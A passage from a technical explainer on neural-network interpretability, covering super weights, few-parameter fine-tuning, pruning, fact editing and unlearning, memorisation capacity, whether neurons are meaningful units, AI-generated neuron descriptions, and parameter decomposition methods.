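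Subramanian and colleagues got the same collapse in five models by deleting the super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. In five others, they deleted the largest weights and saw no measurable effect. They conclude that not all models depend on super weights in this way. But Yu and colleagues had found super weights by looking for extreme activations rather than large weights, so these five models may have super weights that the test missed.

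The super weight is necessary for the answer "cold", but it is just as necessary for unrelated answers, so it doesn't explain how the model connects winter with cold.

### Teaching a skill with 13 numbers

We can adjust a trained network by changing far fewer numbers than it has weights. One way to measure how few is the network's *intrinsic dimension* for a task, an idea that Chunyuan Li and colleagues introduced in 2018. Let θ0 be the list of all D starting weights. Instead of training them separately, we set

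θ = θ0 + P·z,

where z is a short list of d numbers and P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns. Training adjusts only z. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that gives nearly the performance of full training, usually 90%.

With three weights and one trained number, we might have θ0 = (1, 2, 0) and P = (1, −1, 2). If training sets z to 0.1, the new weights are (1.1, 1.9, 0.2), so training one number has changed all three weights. Subramanian and colleagues cite a result by Aghajanyan and colleagues, who needed only 200 trained numbers to reach 90% of full performance when they taught the language model RoBERTa to recognise paraphrases. Each of those numbers shifts weights throughout the model, so the result doesn't mean that 200 of RoBERTa's weights recognise paraphrases.

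Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took this much further. They started from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that leaves a weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to it. Even the smallest version of LoRA trains about 3 million numbers in a model with 8 billion parameters. Their version, TinyLoRA, replaces W with

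W′ = W + UΣ·(Σ_i v_i·P_i)·Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from W and describe the directions in which it acts most strongly. The main experiments use only the top two directions. Each P_i is a small, fixed random matrix, and training adjusts only the numbers v_i, which many matrices in the model can share.

Morris and colleagues used TinyLoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, on school-level maths problems. Training 13 numbers raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and gets a reward for correct answers. When they trained the model to imitate written solutions instead, it reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. They say this is because imitation requires the model to absorb every detail of a solution, including its wording, whereas a reward provides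 at most one bit of information per attempt, and only about whether the answer was right.

Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each take up 26 bytes, as much as the text "A train leaves the station". That is far too little to contain the methods of school maths, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in its weights and training changed only its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. A second set of their tests supports this, because its baseline, taken from another paper, has the same model scoring 88% on these problems before any training. Much of the rise from 76% may therefore reflect the way the model was prompted and presented its answers.

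Training 13 numbers also helped on six sets of maths problems, most of them harder. It raised the average score from 40% to 50%, compared with 55% when all the weights were trained. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers than smaller ones, as we'd expect if they had already learned more. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models of similar ability, possibly because Qwen's earlier training included similar problems. Nobody knows yet how well this works outside maths.

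The effect of a small change depends on the weights that stay the same. In the four-neuron network, changing D's output weight from 1 to 2 produces 2·|x1| only because D's input weight and both of A's weights were already there. Examining only the changed weight would show how the new function differs from the old one, but not how the network computes either one.

The weights that matter most for keeping a model working may be the wrong ones to train. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights of OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, on multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%, no better than guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy to 64%. Subramanian and colleagues call all of the large weights super weights, but Yu and colleagues had found only two super weights in this model. The experiment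 therefore mostly shows that a weight's size is a poor guide to whether we should train it.

### Cutting a model down to one skill

If each skill had its own weights, we could make a specialised model by deleting everything else. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried this first on small networks that had learned artificial tasks. In each task, the network had to determine whether certain groups of input bits contained an odd or even number of 1s, and extra bits indicated which groups to count. The networks learned two families of tasks, each with three groups of bits, which they had to count both separately and together.

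Michaud and colleagues then tried to keep only the combined task from one family. They pruned the hidden neurons that mattered least for it and briefly retrained the network to repair the damage. In many networks, even after they pruned as much as the wanted task allowed, a little training also brought back part of the unwanted task. The amount of overlap between the two tasks depended on the network's random starting weights.

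Training rewards correct outputs whether or not the network keeps tasks in separate neurons. A network can also build one skill from others, and then it can't keep that skill without them. In a related experiment, 27 of 40 networks learned a difficult combined task when they were also trained on its four simple parts, while none of 40 learned it when trained on the combined task alone.

Michaud and colleagues separated the tasks by training the network further with a penalty that pushed the weights of whole neurons towards zero. After this, they could no longer recover the unwanted task. But the penalty changed the network, so the result shows that training can make a skill local, not that the skill was local beforehand.

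Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B to specialise it in Python code. After moderate retraining, a model that had lost randomly chosen parts did as well as one that had lost the parts estimated to matter least for Python. One explanation is that the skill is spread so widely that it hardly matters which parts are removed. Another is that the importance estimates were poor, since they matched the measured effects of ablation only moderately well. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a better pruning method might do better. They didn't test whether the pruned models had lost their other skills.

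### Finding a fact and changing it

A single fact seems more likely than a whole skill to have a definite location. Researchers often look for that location with *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" 92% of the time. Adding random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.1%. The researcher then restores the original activations at one token, a few layers at a time, to see which restorations bring "Seattle" back.

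Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the best place to edit a fact is where tracing finds it, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They used ROME, a method that changes one MLP's output weights so that the model gives a new, false answer. At every layer they tested except the last, ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability.

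Tracing didn't predict where editing would work best. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there. One possible reason is that every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edited MLP can write the new answer strongly enough to outweigh the old one, wherever the old one comes from.

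Results from later studies are mixed on how general this result is. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. The layers identified by tracing closely matched the best layers for editing in one model (a correlation of 0.98) but not in the other (0.33). *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that tracing was a useful guide to where to edit models that process speech.

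The traced location can also depend on the wording. According to *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20 of the same model for different phrasings of the sentence. A tracing result may therefore describe how the model handles one sentence rather than where it stores the fact.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested whether a successful edit shows where a behavior is located in a model. Earlier researchers had made a model more truthful by altering 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because their activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. With the original editing method, these heads worked far better than random ones. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, 16 random heads often worked just as well, and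 5 of 24 single heads picked at random did too. The chosen heads' advantage depended on a weak editing method, so it doesn't show that truthfulness is located in them.

Location may matter more for erasing a fact than for overriding it, because an overridden fact can remain in the weights. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this by putting facts in known places. They trained models on the personal details of groups of invented people, and let training on each group change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the weights. They then tried three methods of making the models forget some of these people, and checked which weights each method changed most.

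The researchers scored precision as the probability that a weight from the right set had changed more than one from outside it, so 0.5 means chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three methods scored 0.515, while a simple method that was given the location to search scored 0.915. The simple method was also the most resistant to an attack in which they trained the model on other people's details and then repeatedly prompted it for the details it was supposed to have forgotten. But for phone numbers and driving licences, the best of the three methods resisted the attack equally well.

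This is good evidence that a method can suppress a fact without finding the weights that store it. It doesn't show that facts normally have such precise locations, because Boglioni and colleagues put them there. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary models may store facts more diffusely. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports that removing some knowledge from a model does less harm to its other knowledge when the two are more separate in the model.

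*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that researchers should target the MLPs where a model looks up a fact rather than the later parts that turn it into an answer. If the fact remains available inside the model, an attacker may find another way to extract it.

### How much can the weights hold?

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much information a weight can store, using small transformers trained on random sequences of tokens. These sequences contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. A sequence of 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possible ones takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits to write down. If the trained model's predictions compress it to 104 bits, the model has stored 600 bits about it.

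As the number of sequences grew, the total information stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits, so most of the added precision stored no more information.

Other estimates of how much each parameter can store differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites about 2 bits per parameter, which Allen-Zhu and Li obtained in 2024 by training models on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.8 bits for another type of small transformer. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) finds that the parameters LoRA trains can store at least 2 bits each in one language model. The rate depends on the model, the data and the training, but all these figures are far below the 16 bits that a weight usually takes up.

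A model with 8 billion parameters can store 3.6 gigabytes at 3.6 bits per parameter, 2 gigabytes at 2 bits, and 0.8 gigabytes at 0.8 bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, so even at 3.6 bits per parameter it could memorise only about 0.05% as much data as it was trained on. It has to make up for this by learning general patterns, which the researchers found models start to do once their capacity is full.

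These figures limit how much a few weights can explain. At 3.6 bits each, a thousand weights hold 450 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph. Even if all 16 bits of each weight carried information, they would hold only 2,000 bytes. If a model has memorised a gigabyte of unrelated facts, no thousand of its weights can contain them all, however we choose them. Dividing up the weights differently wouldn't help, because unrelated facts have no shorter description.

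But these estimates are of how much a model *can* store, and nobody has measured how much of that capacity a large model fills with facts. The pruning results might mean that half of it is empty, or that the tests missed what was lost, since a few thousand questions can cover only a tiny part of several gigabytes.

The limit applies to everything a model knows, not to any single answer. Storing the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas takes only a few bytes, and the model may use the same procedure to look up every state's capital. A short explanation could describe that procedure without listing the capitals.

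## Are neurons the right parts to count?

A single weight rarely does anything a person could describe, so explanations need larger parts, and the number of parts to explain depends on which kind we choose. In the four-neuron network, treating B and C as one part cut the count from six weights to two. The choice makes a much bigger difference in a large model such as Llama 3.1 8B, where each MLP neuron reads and writes through 12,288 weights. A circuit of 200 neurons in that model has 200 parts to explain if we count neurons, or about 2.5 million if we count weights.

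Neurons have one clear advantage as parts. They are built into the network, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, whereas somebody has to choose any other set of directions. Still, most researchers thought for several years that neurons were the wrong choice, until some of them changed their minds in late 2026.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Early studies of image networks found many neurons that matched recognisable concepts. Researchers then found *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to apparently unrelated things, such as cats and cars. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons and each feature activates a different pair of them. There are six pairs, so four neurons can represent six features. If "cat" activates neurons 1 and 2 and "car" activates 1 and 3, neuron 1 is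 active for both, so we have to look at the pair to tell which is present.

This only works if the features rarely occur together. If "cat" occurs with the feature that uses neurons 3 and 4, all four neurons are active. All four are also active if "car" occurs with the feature that uses neurons 2 and 4, so the two cases look identical.

In a network like this, it is arbitrary which features share a neuron, and studying neurons one at a time is close to hopeless. Two results from 2023, both recalled in Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026), seemed to confirm that language models were like this. In a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous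 measure. Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which learn a new set of features to replace the neurons.

A neuron can look polysemantic without any superposition. It may, for example, represent a single concept that the researcher doesn't know, a possibility raised in the discussion of *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. To someone who had never heard of entropy, a neuron that tracked it would seem to respond to a random collection of events, including two gases mixing.

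### Circuits made of neurons

Some of the evidence against neurons came from an unfair comparison. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier studies compared learned features with the MLP's *outputs*, the numbers it adds to the residual stream. The output weights mix all the neurons' activations together to produce these numbers, so the paper uses the activations themselves instead.

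They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The parents", which the model should continue with "are" and not "is". They estimated how much each part contributed to the preference for the right verb, kept the parts with the highest scores and replaced the others with their averages. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

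RelP, a better way of estimating the contributions, closed that gap. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by the number that applies to the current input, holds that number fixed, and then takes a derivative. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. The neurons are also parts of the original network, so there is no reconstruction error to add back.

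Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment on the version of Llama that follows instructions. They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", similar to those Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made it name the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

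The neat groups are less impressive than they look, because the researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons for having suitable descriptions. The interventions are better evidence, because changing a neuron's activation has the same effect however the neuron is described. Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Were the famous examples misread?

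Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the original examples. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with a similar structure.

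Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but Cammarata puts the share at 99% to 100% in the retrained model. Cammarata attributes the original result to an architecture that overloaded the later layers, and to weak tools that made those layers seem even harder to interpret.

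Cammarata then trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, whereas superposition should have made each one respond to more unrelated things. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car where a large one had separate neurons for specific cars. This is the strongest evidence in the essay because it tests a prediction on which the two explanations differ. It comes from an image classifier, though, and depends on judgements about which concepts belong together.

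Cammarata proposes *recursive generalization* to explain the neurons that still look polysemantic. In this process, a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". "Do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected unrelated things.

Neurons in current language models can also have two jobs for a simpler reason. Many models use gated neurons, which compute

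a = SiLU(g·x) · (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the neuron's input, and g and u are two lists of weights. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and u·x can be positive or negative, so the activation a can be strongly positive or negative. The neuron adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is its list of output weights, so a negative activation pushes the stream in the opposite direction from a positive one. Cammarata treats the two signs as separate "poles" of the neuron.

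In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata advises against taking these percentages too precisely, since they depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

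The 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable, because the models, tools and definitions all changed. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer architectures may have made neurons more selective. Gated neurons may let a model hold more features without using more of them at once, and mixture-of-experts models use only some of their neurons on each token.

### What does a neuron add to the model's output?

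Researchers usually describe a neuron by what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at a neuron's output vector and used a tool called the J-lens to work out which concepts that vector adds. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper and the author is John, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention this connection.

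Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one job in Cammarata's sense. The John neuron, for example, has at least two jobs if we sort its inputs by topic, but only one if we look at its output. A neuron with unrelated triggers can still be simple to describe by what it adds.

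They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This answers a worry that each layer represents concepts in its own way, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare.

Facts were less compact, so Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get one wrong. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so a person could make sense of them, but each contributed only a little to the model's recall of the fact.

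### How many neurons does one token need?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, examines how many neurons are in use at a time in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, the experts that the router picks in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping only the 320 with the strongest activations, about 7.8%, and setting the rest to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

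The loss measures how little probability the model gives to the correct next token. If it started at 2, a 2.9% rise would take it to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from about 13.5% to 12.8%. But the loss is an average, so the damage to some tokens could be much larger. The loss would rise by the same amount if the probability of one correct token in 100 fell by a factor of about 330 and the other 99 were unaffected.

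All of these figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose about twentyfold. The same happened in all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, although the size of the increase varied a lot.

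| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The 7.8% figure also excludes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues didn't prune. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, according to inneratom-ai's calculations. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12% for the same loss.

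The router may also explain some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router had sent them. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't yet run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

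These counts are for predicting text in general, whereas the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found only have to choose between two forms of a verb. They also replaced the other neurons with averages, which kept whatever those neurons do in the same way for every sentence. A narrow behaviour can therefore depend on a few hundred neurons even in a model that needs over a hundred thousand to predict each token.

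The strongest neurons can also be the wrong ones to keep, as with the cancelling pair in the four-neuron network. The low loss that Tigges and colleagues measured suggests that this kind of mistake isn't ruinous in their model, but it doesn't show that all 320 neurons are needed.

### The case for learned features

Learned features still do some things better than neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested transcoders against the simpler method of keeping only some of an MLP's own neurons. The transcoders reproduced the MLP's output more accurately and picked out fine-grained concepts better, but the kept neurons were a more faithful substitute for the original model.

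They also found that many transcoder features are really neurons. They counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if the directions it reads and writes both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of one neuron. Across 13 open transcoders, neuron features made up a substantial share of the active features in late layers. The other features, which look more like discoveries of the transcoder, are a less reliable guide to the MLP. They varied more from one training run to the next and didn't match how the MLP responds to small changes in its input.

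Learned directions do seem to explain some older networks better than neurons do. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, neurons gave less complete and harder-to-understand explanations than principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. This fits the idea that older architectures had messier neurons, but it also means we can't assume neurons are good units in every network.

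The connections between parts provide direct evidence for superposition. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, examines a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model has 4,096 possible tokens but only 256 numbers in its residual stream, so the tokens can't all have perpendicular directions. As a result, unrelated parts become connected.

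To find these connections, the researchers calculated *virtual weights*, which measure how strongly one part directly affects another through the residual stream. Of all the possible next tokens, "utions" has the largest virtual weight from the token "IN", as if the model were completing a word. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make predictions worse, though other parts of the model normally outweigh it.

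Deleting the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, but the useful ones that remained still outnumbered the original model's parameters. The researchers used transcoder features because they considered the neurons polysemantic, and they suspect that a better choice of parts would need fewer connections.

Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. Linsefors expects this because compression is more necessary in the stream, and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worth it. Linsefors also notes that when Bushnaq and colleagues split a language model's weights into components, they found fewer active components in the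 MLPs than there were neurons. We might expect more active components if the neurons were sharing many more features.

This position fits most of the evidence. The neuron studies mainly concern what activates a neuron and what it adds, while the Anthropic study shows interference between things that share the residual stream. If Linsefors is right, we could describe every neuron accurately and still find misleading connections between them.

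Treating any direction as having a fixed meaning is also a problem. John Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered towards one task alone but towards an unrelated one when added together. These results count against assuming that a learned feature always means the same thing. The same problem could affect neurons, since each neuron adds the same vector at different strengths. But Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

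### Getting AI agents to describe neurons

A person can't study hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time, but AI models can write and test descriptions of them. For the descriptions that Arora and colleagues used, a language model wrote 20 candidates for each neuron. Another model then tried to predict the neuron's activations from each candidate, and the candidate that gave the best predictions became the neuron's description.

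Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron. They also traced which earlier neurons drive its strong activations and how later parts of the network use its output, then grouped activations with similar causes and effects into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others, though a neuron for Colorado also had a rare tornado mode.

They tested the resulting descriptions in three main ways:

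- **Detection:** a judge model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token. In passages where the neuron was strongly active, the predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it.
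- **Writing:** a model used the description to write new text, which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the easiest, because even a vague description can separate text about Colorado from random text. Simulation requires a description of when the neuron is active and how strongly. The writing test shows that a description can predict something that wasn't in the data. But none of these tests rules out an unusual trigger that nobody has tried.

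*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes a similar objection. If the purpose of interpretability is to anticipate unexpected behaviour, explanations have to work on unfamiliar inputs. The essay suggests testing them on gibberish, tokens known to make models malfunction, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. It offers no experiments, but the concern is reasonable.

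Incomplete descriptions of neurons can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple search program choose neurons based on their descriptions, outputs and most activating texts. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

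AI labelling is now cheap enough to cover every neuron in a model. The *Neuron Persona Library* took all 442,368 MLP neurons of Qwen3-8B, pushed the residual stream along each one's output vector in both directions, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 final replies, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the replies, and no human has checked the labels. In a rerun of 580 clear cases in different batches, 536 gave the same kind of result. The library covers only one question, so a neuron's label may not apply beyond it.

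AI agents make the number of parts less of an obstacle. The work of describing individual neurons grows in proportion to their number, and agents can do it in parallel. Agents have also begun to help with tracing, and Arora and colleagues have built a system that finds and describes circuits automatically. But the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of neurons. Qwen3-8B's neurons form about 98 billion pairs, not counting larger groups.

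Someone still has to make sense of the descriptions. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for a single token, and reading a description of each would take about 33 days at ten seconds per description. Even accurate descriptions of separate neurons can miss what the neurons do together. For example, an agent could correctly describe both B and C as active when x2 is positive without noticing that they always cancel.

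## How can weights be split into separately used parts?

Parameter decomposition is the most direct attempt so far to find the parameters that matter. It tries to write a network's weights as a sum of parts, chosen so that the network uses only a few parts on any one input. It starts from the weights rather than the neurons because nothing in training requires a network to use separate neurons for each function.

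Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector. They split it into a sum of vectors of the same length, called parameter components. If a network had only three weights, (2, 3, 1), we could split them into (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0), or into (1, 3, 1) and (1, 0, 0). A component can therefore include only part of a weight and involve any number of neurons and layers.

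Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in several neurons across several layers. Braun and colleagues argue that a single vector still contains that fact. Changing the weights along this vector should alter the output when the network uses the fact, and removing the vector should make no difference when it doesn't.

### Four requirements

There are infinitely many ways to split a vector, so the method needs rules for choosing one. In the latest version, Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements:

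- The components add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- We can remove the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

The first requirement rules out components that form a different network but happen to give the same answers, which is the problem with transcoders. The second rules out simply listing all the neurons. The third rules out components that look unnecessary only because we removed them all at once, and the fourth rules out treating the whole network as one component.

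Braun and colleagues base their requirements on the minimum description length principle, which holds that the shortest description of the data is the best. Here the description covers the components the network uses on each input. A neuron-by-neuron account would be accurate, but they consider it needlessly long.

### From attribution scores to random removal

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in January 2025. For each input, it uses derivatives to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and adjusts them until the output matches the original network's. Penalties also push the components to add up to the original weights and to involve few layers and directions. Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew, including one that computes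 more functions than it has neurons. It recovered the right components with small errors.

The method was hard to use on larger networks. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, point out that each component takes up as much memory as the whole network. Users also have to choose in advance how many components an input should need, and the method works only for a narrow range of choices. Finally, the method relies on derivatives, which are often a poor guide to what would happen if a component were removed.

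Their stochastic version replaced the full-size components with much smaller pieces, each belonging to one layer, and replaced the derivatives with experiments. A small network predicts how far each piece can be turned down on a given input. Training then turns pieces down at random within those limits to test whether the output stays about the same. This worked on all the earlier toy networks and on two harder ones.

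*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) describes a third method from the same period, local loss landscape decomposition, by Brianna Chrisman and colleagues. The method also looks for directions in parameter space that matter on few inputs, but it uses them to reconstruct derivatives (how the output would change if the weights changed) rather than the weights themselves.

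Christensen and Smith then adapted the stochastic method to transformers. They first trained a two-layer model on a copying task. A special token appears twice in a sequence, and the model has to repeat whatever followed it the first time. In the known solution, the first layer marks the token that came after the special one, and the second layer finds that token and copies it. The decomposition recovered both steps, using a single piece in each of the query, key and value matrices except the last value matrix, which needed 11 because it has to carry the identity of the copied token.

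They also decomposed GPT-2 Small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf, and found 96 active pieces. Suppressing two pieces in the first MLP made "basketball" much less likely, and suppressing another did the same for "golf". Each edit had little effect on the other sentence. After the golf edit, the model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with Tiger Woods. Christensen and Smith suggest they may have found where the model stores these facts. But two sentences are weak evidence for that, and earlier experiments showed that we can often override a fact in places where the model doesn't store it.

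### How adversarial decomposition works

The current method is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, which Bushnaq and colleagues published in 2026. It splits each weight matrix W into

W = Σ_c U_c·V_cᵀ + Δ.

Each piece is a rank-one matrix with a read direction V_c and a write direction U_c. Given activations x, it computes the number V_c·x and outputs U_c multiplied by that number. For example, if V_c = (1, 2) and U_c = (3, 0, 1), the activations (1, 1) give 3, and the piece outputs (9, 0, 3). There can be more pieces than the weight matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Δ is the difference between the weight matrix and the sum of the pieces, so the pieces and Δ always add up to exactly the weight matrix.

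A second network, trained alongside the pieces, predicts each piece's importance g_c at each token. An importance of 1 means that the piece has to stay, and 0 means that it can go. The program then multiplies each piece by a mask,

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)·r_c,

where r_c is between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always keeps a mask of 1. If the importance is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1.

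The program chooses r_c in two ways. One is at random, as in the stochastic version. The other is adversarial: an optimiser looks for the values that do the most damage to the output. Training minimises a weighted sum of five penalties:

| Penalty | What it measures | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | D(original output, output with the worst masks found) | Unneeded pieces can go in any combination |
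| Random reconstruction | D(original output, output with random masks) | The same, for typical combinations |
| Importance | Σ_c g_c^p, averaged over tokens | Few pieces per token |
| Frequency | Σ_c g_c^p · log₂(1 + n_c), averaged over tokens | Simple pieces |
| Remainder | Average square of the entries of Δ | The pieces account for the weights |

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of predictions is from another and is zero if they are identical. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the importance penalty closer to a count of the pieces in use. In the frequency penalty, n_c is the sum of g_c^p over all tokens in the batch.

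The four-neuron network shows why the adversary is useful. Suppose each neuron's output weight is a separate piece, and we claim that on (1, 1) only A's matters. The output is then

y = 2 + 3·(m_B − m_C).

If we remove B and C together, y is still 2, so the claim that they are unneeded would pass a test that removes everything labelled unneeded at once. Random masks give an average squared error of 1.5. The adversary keeps one of the two and removes the other, which raises the squared error to 9. With these pieces, the only way to lower the penalty is to count B and C as needed.

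But training can also change how the weights are divided into pieces. The output weights of B and C can form a single piece that takes the dot product of the four activations with (0, 3, −3, 0). B and C always have the same activation, so this dot product is always zero, and we can remove any amount of the piece without changing the output. A single piece of the input matrix can also pass x2 to both neurons, which keeps their activations equal under any mask. On the input (1, 1), the network then needs only A's two pieces.

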